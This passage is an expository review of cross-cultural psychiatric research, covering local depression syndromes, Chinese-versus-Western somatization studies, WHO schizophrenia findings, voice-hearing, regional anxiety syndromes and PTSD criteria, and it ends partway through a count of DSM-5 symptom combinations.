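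Mayston and colleagues describe a study of this kind in Rwanda after the 1994 genocide. Forty-one people listed problems, the researchers interviewed people whom others would consult about those problems, and another 40 people sorted the symptoms. Two local syndromes, *guhahamuka* and *agahinda*, included all the kinds of symptom that DSM-IV required for post-traumatic stress disorder and depression. In Burundi, one team found that the syndrome *ukutiyemera* corresponded to the DSM's depressive disorders, while another found only partial overlap for the syndrome *akabonge*.

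These results are better evidence for a common core than the matches in Hunan, because the participants named the symptoms without seeing the DSM list.

The fullest recent example comes from fishing and farming communities in southwestern Madagascar, a region with one psychiatrist for about 1.8 million people. Randriamady, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural adaptation and psychometric properties of the 8-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8)*, set out to adapt the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. They held six group discussions, starting with questions about the community's main problems. They then conducted 32 free-listing interviews about the distress syndromes that had come up, and tested the wording on 23 healers, midwives, nurses and others whom people consult.

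Three syndromes emerged. The table compares some of their symptoms with the DSM list for depression.

| Local syndrome | Symptoms that resemble DSM criteria | Symptoms outside the DSM list |
|---|---|---|
| *Fiasan-doha* ("head working") | Low mood, lack of motivation, weight loss | Irritability, headache, being easily startled |
| *Alahelo maré* ("deep sadness") | Low mood, lack of motivation, weight loss, weakness, sleep, suicidal thoughts | Irritability, talking to oneself, speaking nonsense |
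| *Jangobo maré* ("deeply missing someone") | Low mood, lack of motivation, weight loss, weakness, sleep, suicidal thoughts | Irritability, talking to oneself, speaking nonsense |

*Fiasan-doha* is a general kind of distress that resembles "thinking too much". The other two syndromes resemble both depression and grief, and *jangobo maré* usually follows the end of a romance. None of the three is identical to major depression, but the team found its two core DSM symptoms, low mood and loss of interest, in all of them.

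The finding about loss of interest depends on the translation of *tsy mazoto*, the phrase participants used most. The team took it to mean "unmotivated" and counted it as loss of interest. But when they tested the phrase, they found that without context it could also suggest laziness, boredom or tiredness, so they left it out of the questionnaire and wrote "little interest and pleasure" instead. If some participants meant tiredness, the overlap with the core DSM symptoms would be smaller than it looks.

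The PHQ-8 has a single question about "poor appetite or overeating", but nobody in Madagascar had mentioned eating more or gaining weight as part of a syndrome. Many of those who tested the question saw overeating as a sign of health. In a poor region where cooking takes effort, eating a lot suggests that a household is doing well.

Participants did mention crying, withdrawing from conversation and staying at home, none of which has its own question in the PHQ-8. Randriamady and colleagues added all three to the version they now use, but analysed only the original eight questions. The answers from 809 people fitted a single underlying dimension. Loss of interest was most closely related to it. Fatigue was least closely related, perhaps because most people in these villages fish or farm for a living and can be tired without being depressed.

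About 8% of the respondents scored 10 or more. No clinician interviewed them to find out how many were depressed, so the right cut-off for the region is still unknown.

### An official word that villagers did not know

Researchers can ask about sensible symptoms but use a name for the illness that people don't recognize. A 2005 survey in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, used the word *bishonnota*, the literal Bangla translation of "depression", and found a rate of only 0.8%. Selim later visited two of the villages for *Cultural Dimensions of Depression in Bangladesh* (2010) and talked to 50 people, including ten whom the survey had identified as having had a depressive episode. Only the local doctor and one other person recognized the word.

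Selim read participants a short description of someone who had headaches, stomach pain, weakness, tiredness and poor sleep, was worried and irritable, and could not relax or enjoy life. Most called this *chinta rog* (worry illness) or used the English word "tension". They talked first about aches, dizziness and burning sensations, and after a little probing they also described sadness, hopelessness and a mind that was never at rest.

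The villagers mostly blamed social problems such as poverty, debt and the cost of dowries for their daughters, and some listed these worries among the signs of the illness. Although they reported bodily complaints, most agreed with a scooter driver who said that the trouble starts in the mind and then affects the body.

Selim suggests that the survey may have missed many depressed people because it used an unfamiliar word. That is plausible, but nobody repeated the survey with a more familiar word, so the size of any error is unknown. Asking about *chinta rog* might instead have wrongly counted people with ordinary money worries as depressed.

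The study also does not show that *chinta rog* is depression. The villagers gave that name to a description Selim read out, which was mostly about bodily symptoms, as she acknowledges, and did not mention sadness. The local doctor thought the description fitted both depression and anxiety.

### What 138 studies have in common

A review of many local studies can look for a worldwide pattern that studies of a few villages cannot establish. In *How is depression experienced around the world?*, Haroz, Ritchey and colleagues (2017) searched nine databases and found 138 qualitative studies, published between 1976 and 2015, that covered 170 populations and 77 nationalities or ethnic groups. They recorded which features of depression each study reported and compared how often each feature came up.

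Seven of the 15 most frequent features were DSM-5 criteria for major depression. The top three in both Western and non-Western populations were low mood, fatigue and sleep problems. Other common features, including social isolation, crying, anger and general pain, are not criteria. Two of the DSM's nine symptoms, poor concentration and visible agitation or slowness, seldom came up.

The review gives some support to both universalists and their critics. Sadness ranked at the top in every part of the world, which is hard to square with the idea that non-Western people experience depression only as bodily symptoms. But more than half of the most frequent features are not on the list that clinicians use. These findings best fit a middle position, in which the core of depression is widespread but the rest of the diagnostic checklist fits less well.

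Even the agreement about sadness is partly a product of the method. The reviewers searched for studies of depression, and people are likely to mention sadness when researchers ask them about depression. Mayston and colleagues note that Haroz and colleagues were aware of this circularity. The African studies in the later review have a similar weakness. Only eight of about two dozen began with fully open questions in the community, while eleven included people who already had a diagnosis or had screened positive for depression.

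### Why mentions are not rates

Interviewers choose participants for what they can describe, so the sample does not represent the population, and the features mentioned most often may not be its most common symptoms. The Dhaka team picked 60 men from a survey of 824 and deliberately included a larger share of the most distressed, to hear about severe distress. That group made up 26 of the 60 men, compared with 211 of the 824 surveyed.

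Participants' own estimates don't reliably show how common a condition is or whom it affects most. In Matlab, Bangladesh, men and women each told Selim that *chinta rog* affected their own sex more. One healer, who blamed it on an evil spirit, estimated that 99% of people had the spirit.

It is also hard to interpret how rarely people mention a symptom. In Madagascar, the team recorded only one mention of suicidal thoughts. They normally left out symptoms with fewer than two mentions, but kept this one because of its importance. The single mention doesn't show that hardly anyone there thinks of suicide, since people may be ashamed to raise the subject or may not regard it as a symptom. Reports of poor concentration may be rare in the worldwide review for a similar reason, since someone doing familiar manual work might not notice it as readily as a student would.

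People's answers also depend on who is asking. Few villagers in Matlab blamed spirits, but Selim suspected they thought she did not want to hear ghost stories. Africans already receiving care for HIV were more likely than others to describe their depression in medical terms.

To learn how common a symptom is, researchers have to ask a representative sample the same question, and interviews can help them choose the questions. *Development and cross-cultural testing of the International Depression Symptom Scale (IDSS)* (Haroz, Bass and colleagues, 2017) describes a 29-item questionnaire based partly on the worldwide review and tested on 147 clinic patients in Yangon, Myanmar. Its scores helped predict how much difficulty patients had with everyday tasks, even after the team accounted for PHQ-9 scores. Some of that advantage may come from its length, since it has about three times as many questions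 as the PHQ-9.

The team also asked 60 of the patients what some of the questions meant to them. Most thought that stomach pain came from a medical problem or spicy food, and only one person mentioned stress. They attributed other aches to illness, hard work or cold weather. Depressed people may often mention pain when they describe their illness, but many people in a clinic have pain for other reasons. A question about pain can therefore raise a questionnaire's sensitivity and lower its specificity.

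## Depressed patients compared across countries

Psychiatrists have long thought that depressed people in East Asia complain about their bodies, while depressed Westerners complain about their minds. Kleinman's patients in Hunan seem to fit this pattern. Ryder, Yang and Heine report in *Somatization vs. Psychologization of Emotional Distress* that 90% of them gave headaches as a chief complaint and only 9% gave depressed mood. But Kleinman had no Western patients for comparison. To test the contrast, researchers have to ask patients in both places the same questions.

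The East Asian emphasis on bodily symptoms is usually called somatization, and some researchers call the Western emphasis on psychological symptoms psychologization. Ryder, Yang and Heine point out that "somatization" can mean several things. One patient might feel depression mainly in the body and deny sadness however carefully a clinician asked. Another might admit to sadness but care more about the headaches. A third might feel exactly what a Western patient feels but mention only headaches until asked about sadness.

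### The first complaint and the checklist

*Do the Chinese somatize depression?* (Parker, Cheah and Roy, 2001) compared 50 depressed Chinese outpatients in Malaysia with 50 depressed white outpatients in Australia. A psychiatrist asked the patients which symptom was their main reason for coming to the clinic. In the Malaysian group, 60% named a bodily symptom, compared with 13% in the Australian group.

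The patients then went through a list of 39 symptoms, and the bodily complaints of the two groups looked much more alike.

| Symptom in the past week | Malaysian Chinese | Australian |
|---|---|---|
| Body aches and pains | 64% | 64% |
| Insomnia | 84% | 86% |
| Headaches | 78% | 60% |
| Chest pain | 62% | 33% |
| Depressed mood | 70% | 98% |
| Guilt | 68% | 90% |
| Feeling helpless or hopeless | 36% | 94% |

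When the team combined the answers into two scores, the groups differed about three times as much on psychological symptoms as on bodily ones. So the Malaysian patients differed more in mentioning bodily symptoms first than in having them, and they reported fewer psychological symptoms even when the list named those symptoms. They were probably not less ill, since the psychiatrists rated them as somewhat more severely depressed, although a different psychiatrist rated the patients in each country.

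The Malaysian psychiatrist also sat with the patients while they filled in the list, to make sure they understood it. Patients who were reluctant to admit to hopelessness in front of a doctor may therefore have under-reported it.

Patients with more bodily symptoms do not necessarily have fewer psychological ones. In *Are American psychiatric outpatients more depressed than Chinese outpatients?*, Hurwicz, Yamamoto and colleagues compared 99 Taiwanese patients with 97 Americans. The Taiwanese group scored higher on both bodily symptoms and depression.

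### Changsha and Toronto

In 2008 the psychologist Andrew Ryder and his colleagues published a more thorough test, which compared 175 Chinese outpatients in Changsha, at the hospital where Kleinman had worked, with 107 Canadians of European descent in Toronto. Patients needed only one core symptom of depression or neurasthenia from DSM-IV, ICD-10 or the Chinese manual of the time, even if they did not meet the DSM criteria for depression. Someone who was exhausted but not sad could therefore take part.

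An interviewer asked each patient why they had come, and the team recorded the first four problems the patient mentioned. The interviewer then asked about a fixed set of symptoms and rated each from 0 to 3. Patients also completed a questionnaire. The table combines the results as reported in *Beyond "somatization" and "psychologization"* (a later paper by Dere, Ryder and others) and in Kalibatseva and Leong (2011), *Depression among Asian Americans*.

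| Method | Bodily symptoms | Psychological symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | More in Changsha, but the gap shrank markedly after adjustment for demographics | More in Toronto |
| Structured interview | More in Changsha | More in Toronto |
| Questionnaire | No difference | More in Toronto |

The difference in bodily symptoms appeared only with some methods, while the difference in psychological symptoms appeared with every method. Ryder's team therefore argued that Western psychologization may be the more distinctive pattern. They also objected to the word "somatization" because it implies that sadness and guilt are the real illness and that headaches are a substitute for them.

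Major depression was more common in the Toronto group, however. In Toronto, 69 of the 107 patients met the DSM-IV criteria for a major depressive episode, compared with 87 of the 175 in Changsha. The Changsha clinic treated "neurosis", including anxiety, and most of its patients had referred themselves. The Toronto clinic specialized in depression and took patients from family doctors, whom it encouraged to check that depression was the main problem. The higher rate of depression could explain why the Toronto group reported more psychological symptoms, but not why they reported fewer bodily ones in the interviews, since a more depressed group should have more of both.

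The Toronto patients had probably also had more practice talking to clinicians about their problem. Only 22% had first sought help for it within the past month, compared with 42% in Changsha. The Changsha patients may also have been a more select group, because China had 1.5 psychiatrists per 100,000 people and Canada had 12.6. In Taiwan, according to *The structure of the symptoms of major depression*, people with depression were only a third as likely to seek professional help as those in comparable American surveys, and were much more impaired. Clinic patients may therefore be unrepresentative in different ways in each country.

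### The same patients, symptom by symptom

An average over eight psychological symptoms can hide one that goes the other way, so Dere and colleagues looked at each symptom in the two interviews separately. Depressed mood, the symptom that Chinese patients supposedly avoid, was an exception. When the interviewer asked only why they had come, 56% of the Changsha patients and 49% of the Toronto patients mentioned it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the structured interview too, the Changsha patients reported slightly more of it. They also reported more of what the researchers labelled "suppressed emotions". The label is misleading, because patients were asked whether events that would normally affect them emotionally no longer did, and those who said yes were describing numbness they had noticed.

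Hopelessness showed the largest difference in the opposite direction. Nine patients in Toronto mentioned it unprompted, compared with two in Changsha. Dere and colleagues suggest that Western patients stand out less for reporting painful feelings than for elaborating on them, for example by concluding that nothing will get better. The Malaysian results fit this only in part, because hopelessness again showed the widest gap but the Malaysian patients also reported less depressed mood.

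Common bodily symptoms such as insomnia and weight loss followed the expected pattern, except for pain, which was about equal in the two cities. But some patients with depression sleep or eat more than usual, and these symptoms were unexpectedly more common in Toronto.

| Symptom in the structured interview | Changsha | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Weight gain | 2% | 16% |
| Increased appetite | 1% | 11% |
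| Sleeping too much | 6% | 18% |

Researchers usually leave overeating, weight gain and oversleeping out of their scales of bodily symptoms, since a patient can't score for both weight loss and weight gain at once. The scales therefore omit some of the bodily complaints that the Canadians reported more often than the patients in Changsha. People in Changsha may have eaten more when depressed but not thought of it as a problem to take to a psychiatrist. The difference does not extend to all Chinese patients, because Parker and colleagues found that 82% of their Malaysian Chinese patients reported sleeping too much, compared with 36% of the Australians.

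### Patients elsewhere in the world

A World Health Organization study of primary care in 1991 and 1992 found 1,146 patients with major depression at 15 centres in 14 countries, including China, India, Turkey, France, Germany and the United States. Dere and colleagues use the study to show that whether bodily depression is mainly Chinese or non-Western, and therefore rare in Western clinics, depends on which meaning of somatization one uses.

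Overall, 69% of these patients gave only bodily symptoms as their reason for seeing the doctor. The share ranged from 45% in Paris to 95% in Turkey. The odds of giving only bodily symptoms were 1.8 times as high at centres where patients had no regular doctor.

Half of the patients had several bodily symptoms that no medical condition explained, and only 11% denied psychological symptoms when asked directly. Neither figure varied significantly between centres, which suggests that depressed patients differ more in which symptoms they raise with a doctor than in which symptoms they have.

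That is good evidence against the idea that whole populations have depression without sadness, but it has two weaknesses. The centres averaged about 76 depressed patients each, so around eight per centre would have denied psychological symptoms, too few to detect any but large differences between centres. The DSM criteria also excluded anyone who denied both low mood and loss of interest, so the 11% could not include them.

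Most direct comparisons are between East Asians and people of European descent. One exception is *Cross-cultural comparison of somatic-depressive symptom networks in Chinese and Rwandan adolescents* (Niwenahisemo, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed secondary-school students rather than patients, 2,017 in Chongqing and 1,813 in Kigali. Its detailed results show that 64% of the Rwandans had at least mild bodily symptoms, against 29% of the Chinese students. The paper's summary instead reports bodily symptoms as more common in China, at 71% against 64%, but the 71% is the share of Chinese students with few or no bodily symptoms. More Rwandans also had at least mild depressive symptoms on the PHQ-9 (55% against 29%), so they did not have bodily symptoms in place of psychological ones.

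The team also identified the symptoms with the strongest ties to the others. These included guilt and suicidal thoughts in Rwanda, and dizziness and depressed mood in China. Tiredness and poor sleep connected the bodily symptoms to the depressive ones in both countries, but this was almost inevitable because both questionnaires ask about tiredness and sleep.

Research on other groups also finds bodily and psychological symptoms side by side. *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups* covers 14 papers on people of South Asian descent. Twelve of them reported low mood, eight reported pain and eight reported poor sleep, though these counts don't show how many patients had each symptom. The *Systematic review on somatization in a transcultural context* describes a Spanish study in which young Latin American immigrants had more depressive symptoms than native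 Spaniards of their age but did not differ in bodily symptoms. In another study it covers, depression and bodily symptoms were strongly associated among both Japanese and American students.

### What patients volunteer, and how it has changed

Researchers have repeatedly studied depressed Chinese immigrants at South Cove, a community health centre in Boston. In an early study, which the team later summarized in Psychiatric Times, 76% of depressed patients in primary care gave a physical symptom as their chief complaint, and none gave depressed mood. But when the same patients completed a depression rating scale, more than 90% reported depressed mood.

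A later study at South Cove used the same interview as an earlier one there but got different answers. In *Illness beliefs of Chinese American immigrants with major depressive disorder*, Chen, Hung and colleagues (2015) interviewed 190 depressed Chinese immigrants in primary care at the centre. These patients were more likely to complain of depressed mood than of physical symptoms, and most thought psychological stress was the most likely cause of their problem.

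In *Depressed Chinese Americans present predominantly psychological symptoms*, Yeung, Norton and colleagues (2021) examined the complaints of 57 depressed Chinese immigrants in Boston whose doctors had referred them to a behavioural health clinic. About 70% presented psychological symptoms and only 5% bodily ones. But they counted insomnia, low energy and loss of appetite as neutral, whereas Parker and colleagues had counted sleep problems and lack of energy as bodily. Another 16% of the patients had only neutral symptoms. Adding them to the bodily group raises it to 21%, still far below the 76% in the early study.

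The setting probably explains some of the remaining gap, because people going to a behavioural health clinic know what it treats and are likely to mention the problem that got them referred. But the setting cannot explain the results of Chen and colleagues, whose patients were in primary care like the earlier patients.

Something similar may have happened in Hunan, where 9% of Kleinman's patients gave depressed mood as a chief complaint in 1980 and 56% of the Changsha patients mentioned it in 2002. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Kleinman had chosen people with a diagnosis of neurasthenia and the later patients could name four problems each. Still, a rise that large is hard to explain by method alone. By 2002, doctors at the hospital seldom diagnosed neurasthenia, so patients had less reason to describe themselves in its terms. Dere and colleagues think the accepted way of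 presenting distress changed within a generation, but add that people in the countryside or in general medical clinics may still be less willing to mention depressed mood.

### Stigma, the patient's role, language and attention

The most common explanation for bodily complaints is stigma. Chinese families often try to hide mental illness from the community because it reflects on the whole family in a way that a headache does not. Ryder, Yang and Heine cite several studies in which Chinese people were much more willing to seek professional help for symptoms they regarded as medical. In the Changsha and Toronto comparison, the difference in bodily symptoms disappeared when patients wrote their answers instead of telling an interviewer, as it would if embarrassment had caused it.

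But more than half of the patients in Changsha brought up depressed mood unasked, though embarrassment should have kept them quiet about that too. The Boston results also fit this explanation poorly. As patients came to describe their problems in psychological terms, their average stigma score rose, and nearly half of those whom Chen and colleagues interviewed would have concealed the name of their problem from other people. Perhaps people feel a need to hide the problem only once they think of it as depression. Stigma could then be partly a result of psychological complaints, as well as a reason for avoiding them.

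A simpler explanation is that patients tell doctors about the problems they think doctors treat. They need not feel anything different from what Western patients feel. This fits the early Boston patients well, since they left sadness out of their complaints but reported it readily on a form. It also fits the World Health Organization's finding about patients without a regular doctor, who may see little point in confiding in a stranger. In a study that Kalibatseva and Leong review, students in Hong Kong tended to report bodily symptoms instead of depressed feelings even though they knew the problem was psychological.

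Research has not supported some writers' earlier belief that Chinese speakers lack words for emotions and have to use bodily metaphors instead, according to Ryder, Yang and Heine. The Changsha patients described their mood in words roughly equivalent to "depressed" and "sad". Translation can still distort a comparison. In the Malaysian study, 84% of the Chinese patients reported suicidal thoughts but only 40% reported thoughts of death. These figures are hard to reconcile if the patients understood both questions as an English speaker would. The researchers checked the forms by having a second translator put them back into English, but did not test whether the questions meant the same thing to both groups.

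These explanations are all weakened by the fact that researchers mostly proposed them after seeing the results. Ryder, Yang and Heine recommend a stricter test. When one country is both richer and happier than another, wealth is a believable explanation only if richer people are also happier within each country. Likewise, whatever makes Chinese patients report more bodily symptoms than Canadians should also distinguish the Chinese patients who report many from those who report few.

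One possible explanation is externally oriented thinking, which Ryder's team measured in Changsha and Toronto. People who score high on it attend to outside events and practical details more than to their own feelings. This habit partly accounted for the difference in bodily symptoms, and later studies traced some of the cultural difference in the habit to people's values. But because the team measured everything at about the same time, the results cannot show whether the habit came before the symptoms.

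East Asian patients do react emotionally. In experiments that Kalibatseva and Leong describe, depressed people of East Asian descent cried more than healthy ones during a sad film, while depressed European Americans showed less sadness than healthy ones. The psychologists who ran the experiments think that depression makes it harder to follow the rules of one's culture, whether those call for showing feelings or restraining them. The numbness that patients reported in Changsha does not fit this theory very well, because it resembles restraint. But what people tell an interviewer may differ from what they do during a film.

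Chinese patients don't seem to have a fixed habit of attending to the body, either. In a further analysis of the Changsha and Toronto patients, which Dere and colleagues cite, the Chinese group reported focusing on bodily symptoms more than the Canadians did when depressed, but less when anxious.

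## Psychosis, anxiety, trauma and eating disorders across cultures

Depressed patients in different countries seem to differ more in what they tell a doctor than in which symptoms they have. Other disorders may not follow this pattern. This section starts with psychosis because the World Health Organization (WHO) has compared it across more countries, and with more uniform methods, than researchers have compared most other disorders. People with psychosis lose touch with reality, typically by hearing voices or holding false beliefs that argument does not change. Schizophrenia is its best-known long-term form.

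### Schizophrenia: core symptoms and new cases

The first WHO study began in 1967 and used one standardized interview with patients in nine countries. The great majority of patients at every centre shared core symptoms: hearing voices, feeling controlled by something outside themselves, taking ordinary events as messages about themselves, showing little emotion and not thinking they were ill (Draguns and Tanaka-Matsumi, 2003, *Assessment of psychopathology across and within cultures*). Jablensky, who helped run the WHO studies, finds it striking in *Schizophrenia and Related Psychoses* (2018) that people with such different beliefs describe these experiences so similarly, down to voices that comment on them in the third person.

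A later study, at twelve centres in ten countries, also counted new cases. Researchers looked for everyone in a defined area who contacted a service for the first time with possible schizophrenia, including people who went to traditional healers in the poorer countries. They then followed the patients for two years. The study's report, *Schizophrenia* by Jablensky, Sartorius and colleagues (1992), concludes that the illness occurs everywhere and that the similarities in its features are more striking than the differences.

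The number of new cases depended on the definition. Under a broad definition, the yearly rate ranged from about 0.1 per 1,000 people in Prague, Cali and Ibadan to 0.42 in the countryside around Chandigarh in India. Under a narrow definition, which required certain classical symptoms, the rate in nearly every area fell between 0.06 and 0.14, and the differences could have been due to chance. The narrow rates varied less even though they were based on fewer cases, which should have made them vary more. Jablensky therefore thinks the narrow form is a more uniform illness that occurs about equally often in different populations.

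*The Global Prevalence of Schizophrenia* (2005) reports Kleinman's objection that the WHO teams selected patients with a template of psychotic symptoms and left out everyone who did not fit it, the people most likely to reveal cultural differences. The objection weakens the finding about symptoms, since patients chosen for having certain symptoms will resemble one another. It weakens the count of new cases less, because the template would not make similar numbers of people fit it in Nottingham and Nagasaki.

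Even the patients who fitted the template differed between poorer and richer countries. The illness began suddenly in 40.3% of cases in the poorer countries and 10.9% in the richer ones. Catatonic schizophrenia, in which a patient may stay motionless for long periods, made up 10.3% of cases in the poorer countries and 1.2% in the richer ones. Infections can cause psychosis and are more common in poor countries, but they do not seem to explain much of the difference. When the researchers screened some 500 people with psychotic illnesses in India and Nigeria, they excluded only 11.7% because of a physical disease.

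A newer study, *Epidemiology of Untreated Psychoses in 3 Diverse Settings in the Global South* (Morgan, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), found larger differences in rates. It covered untreated psychosis of every kind, not just schizophrenia, and identified 1,038 people. The yearly rate per 100,000 adults was 14.4 in Ibadan in Nigeria, 20.7 in Kancheepuram in southern India and 59.1 in northern Trinidad. Brief psychosis accounted for 17% of the cases in Trinidad but only one of the 268 in Kancheepuram.

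But the researchers also found people differently at the two sites. They found 98% of the patients in Trinidad through mental health services and 84% of those in Kancheepuram through local informants. Half of the patients in Kancheepuram had been psychotic for more than four and a half years. An informant is unlikely to mention a neighbour whose psychosis lasted three weeks, so the researchers may have greatly undercounted brief psychosis there.

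The contrast within Trinidad is harder to explain by differences in method. African Trinidadians had a rate of 85.4 and Indian Trinidadians a rate of 43.9, although the researchers looked for cases in both groups through the same services. They also used a standard interview to make diagnoses, which should limit the over-diagnosis of schizophrenia that Black patients face in ordinary clinics. The gap could still reflect poverty or discrimination rather than culture.

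### Do patients in poorer countries recover better?

The most disputed WHO finding is about what happens to patients later. The table gives some of the two-year results of the ten-country study.

| Over two years | Poorer countries | Richer countries |
|---|---|---|
| No complete remission at any time | 24.1% | 57.2% |
| Impaired social functioning throughout | 15.7% | 41.6% |
| Psychotic for more than three quarters of the time | 15.1% | 20.2% |
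| On antipsychotic drugs for more than three quarters of the time | 15.9% | 60.8% |
| Never in hospital | 55.5% | 8.1% |

Over the two years, patients in the poorer countries were only slightly less likely to be psychotic most of the time, but much more likely to become completely well at some point. Jablensky attributes this second difference mainly to longer periods of good health after an episode, not to shorter or milder episodes. Some researchers credit families and local beliefs for the better outcomes. According to *Measuring emotions* (2026), Waxler, who studied patients in Sri Lanka, argued that villagers expected severe psychosis to be brief and curable, and that blaming it on supernatural agents spared the patient guilt.

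A sudden onset predicts a good recovery, and sudden onsets were far more common in the poorer countries. *The abilities of improved schizophrenia patients to work and live independently* (2009), a ten-year study from Mumbai, mentions the argument that many of the Indian patients had not schizophrenia but an acute and transient psychosis, which goes away by itself. This would explain part of the poorer countries' advantage, but in Jablensky's account both the type of onset and the type of country predicted the outcome.

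*INTREPID II* (2020), the plan for a study in India, Nigeria and Trinidad, points out that the WHO results came from only three countries in the Global South. *Conceptualizing and contextualizing functioning in people with severe mental disorders* (2015) adds that the WHO researchers recruited from treatment centres and lost touch with many patients, both of which may have made outcomes in the poorer countries look better than they were.

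Other studies don't show a consistent advantage for poorer countries. *Questioning an axiom* (Cohen, Patel and colleagues, 2008) collected 23 long-term studies from 11 low- and middle-income countries and found that outcomes varied. A 2012 meta-analysis, described in *Reprioritising global mental health* (2023), found no significant advantage once it left out the WHO studies.

Results differ widely even within India. In Madras (now Chennai), 59 of 76 patients had no symptoms after ten years, but the Mumbai study found a good long-term outcome in only 30.5%. Of the Chandigarh patients who did badly in their first two years, 47% had died by the 15-year follow-up. Cohen and colleagues want outcome assessments to count such deaths, since a study that includes only survivors makes the illness look less dangerous than it is. Patients in some poor countries probably did recover better in the early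 years, but the evidence does not show that patients in poor countries generally do better.

### The voices people hear

Hearing voices is a core symptom of schizophrenia everywhere, but how unpleasant the voices are may vary from place to place. In a study published in 2015, the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann and psychiatrists in India and Ghana interviewed 60 people who heard voices, 20 each in San Mateo (California), Accra (Ghana) and Chennai (India). All met the inclusion criteria for schizophrenia, although some also had mood symptoms.

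| Number of people, out of 20 | San Mateo | Accra | Chennai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the voices mostly or entirely positive | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Heard commands to hurt themselves or others | 14 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Heard a god speak aloud | 5 | 16 | 6 |
| Did not know who was speaking | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Described their condition with a diagnosis | 17 | 2 | 4 |

In Chennai, 11 people heard relatives scold and advise them. One woman heard female relatives tell her to die, but also to bathe, shop and cook. Americans more often heard strangers and described the voices as an assault or as a symptom of a brain disease. Still, people in all three places heard both good and bad voices, and some in each place hated their voices.

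Birnbaum's distinction fits these results quite well, in that the illness would cause the voices and culture would shape whose voices people think they hear. Luhrmann goes further and argues that what people expect of minds and spirits changes what they actually hear, including how cruel the voices are. Interviews cannot establish this, because people who hear equally harsh voices may describe them differently. In Accra, some patients took a while to admit to hearing bad voices. Six of those who reported no commands to fight or kill were in hospital because of violent acts, so such commands may have been more common than the table shows.

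The samples were also small and not well matched. The Accra patients were in hospital, younger and more seriously ill than the others. That should have made their voices worse, if anything, so it does not explain why half of them liked what they heard. Luhrmann interviewed the patients in both San Mateo and Accra, so a change of interviewer cannot explain the difference between those two groups, though psychiatrists did the interviews in Chennai. Religion alone is not a good explanation either, since 15 of the Americans were clearly religious and the five who heard God mostly disliked their voices. The study is reasonable evidence that harsh voices are not inevitable in schizophrenia, but much weaker evidence about how common they are in any country.

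### Three local syndromes of anxiety

Psychiatrists have names for several kinds of anxiety that each seem specific to one region. Each could be a separate disorder, a local variant of a familiar one, or an idiom of distress that people use whether or not they are ill.

*Taijin kyofusho* is a Japanese term for a fear of offending or embarrassing others, for example by blushing, staring or smelling bad. People with social anxiety disorder, the nearest DSM diagnosis, typically fear their own embarrassment, but Western patients also worry about offending others. When the psychiatrist Yujuan Choy and colleagues questioned 181 American and 64 Korean patients with the disorder, about three quarters in each country reported at least one feature of the offensive type of *taijin kyofusho*. The DSM-5 criteria for social anxiety disorder now mention offending others.

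Most cases of *taijin kyofusho* are therefore probably a variant of social anxiety disorder, and Draguns and Tanaka-Matsumi also call it a culturally shaped variant. The diagnosis depends partly on the doctor, since they describe research in which psychiatrists in Tokyo, Beijing and Honolulu watched the same videotapes and disagreed about such cases. The severe form is harder to classify, because patients who are certain that they smell bad, whatever anyone says, have something closer to a delusion than to shyness.

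An *ataque de nervios* (attack of nerves) is a sudden loss of control that people in Puerto Rico and elsewhere in Latin America recognize. The person may scream, cry, tremble, lash out or fall down, often at a funeral or after a family quarrel. Draguns and Tanaka-Matsumi cite a survey in which *ataques*, if they are counted as a psychiatric disorder, were the second most common one in Puerto Rico, close behind generalized anxiety disorder.

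*Ataques* resemble panic attacks, but they usually follow something upsetting, whereas panic disorder requires unexpected attacks. When Roberto Lewis-Fernández and colleagues studied 66 people from the Dominican Republic and Puerto Rico, only about a third of *ataques* met the criteria for a panic attack. A variant of one disorder should overlap with it more than this, though Draguns and Tanaka-Matsumi call *ataques* a variant, as they do *taijin kyofusho*. Many people have one *ataque* at a time of grief and are otherwise well. The term is best understood as an idiom that people with panic disorder, depression or no disorder might use.

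*Khyâl* attacks are much closer to panic. Many Cambodians believe that *khyâl*, a wind-like substance, can rise through the body with the blood and stop the breath or damage the brain. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Devon Hinton, who treated Cambodian refugees in the United States, described how this belief can intensify an attack. A woman who feels dizzy after standing up quickly may take the dizziness as a sign that *khyâl* is rising. She becomes frightened, and her fear makes her heart pound and her dizziness worse. An American might go through the same steps while fearing a heart attack. A *khyâl* attack often meets the criteria for a panic attack, so it is probably a variant of one, but the belief also affects which sensations set off an attack.

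### Chinese and Canadian patients with anxiety

*Anxiety symptom presentations in Han Chinese and Euro-Canadian outpatients* (Zhou, Dere and colleagues, 2011) compared 154 patients from Changsha with 79 from Toronto, all of whom had at least one significant anxiety problem. The Changsha patients focused on their bodies less than the Toronto patients when anxious. The team had expected the Chinese patients either to emphasize bodily symptoms more, as with depression, or not to differ from the Canadians.

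The team used a questionnaire about bodily reactions to anxiety, with items such as "my heart beats faster". The Toronto group also had more panic attacks, which involve strong physical symptoms, while the Changsha group had more worry and obsessions.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that worry may be more acceptable in China, where it can show concern for other people, than in North America, where people are expected to appear confident. They proposed this explanation for the Canadian scores after seeing the results, and have not tested it. The result itself is also preliminary, because the seven questions about bodily anxiety were only weakly related to one another in Toronto, so the scale may not have measured a single tendency there. The questions were also about how patients usually react, not about their current symptoms.

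### After trauma

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) follows an event such as war, rape or a serious accident. People far from American clinics describe similar problems, such as the Rwandan syndrome *guhahamuka*, although critics have called PTSD a product of American psychiatry after the Vietnam War.

Hinton and Lewis-Fernández reviewed the evidence in 2011 and concluded that PTSD is valid across cultures, though its symptoms are not equally prominent everywhere. Nightmares, intrusive memories and constant alarm recur in very different populations. Avoidance, emotional numbness and bodily complaints vary more, and bodily complaints can be central for some survivors. Among Cambodian refugees, for example, dizziness may bring back memories of forced labour and starvation under the Khmer Rouge and set off a *khyâl* attack.

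The two manuals deal with this variety differently. DSM-5 lists 20 symptoms in four groups: five of intrusion, two of avoidance, seven of changed thoughts and mood, and six of arousal. A patient needs at least one from each of the first two groups and two from each of the others. ICD-11 requires only three things besides impairment: reliving the event as if it were happening again, avoiding reminders of it, and a persistent sense of threat. Researchers usually measure each of these with two questions and require a yes to at least one. The number of symptom combinations that qualify is then

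DSM-5: 31 × 3 × 120 × 57 = 636,120

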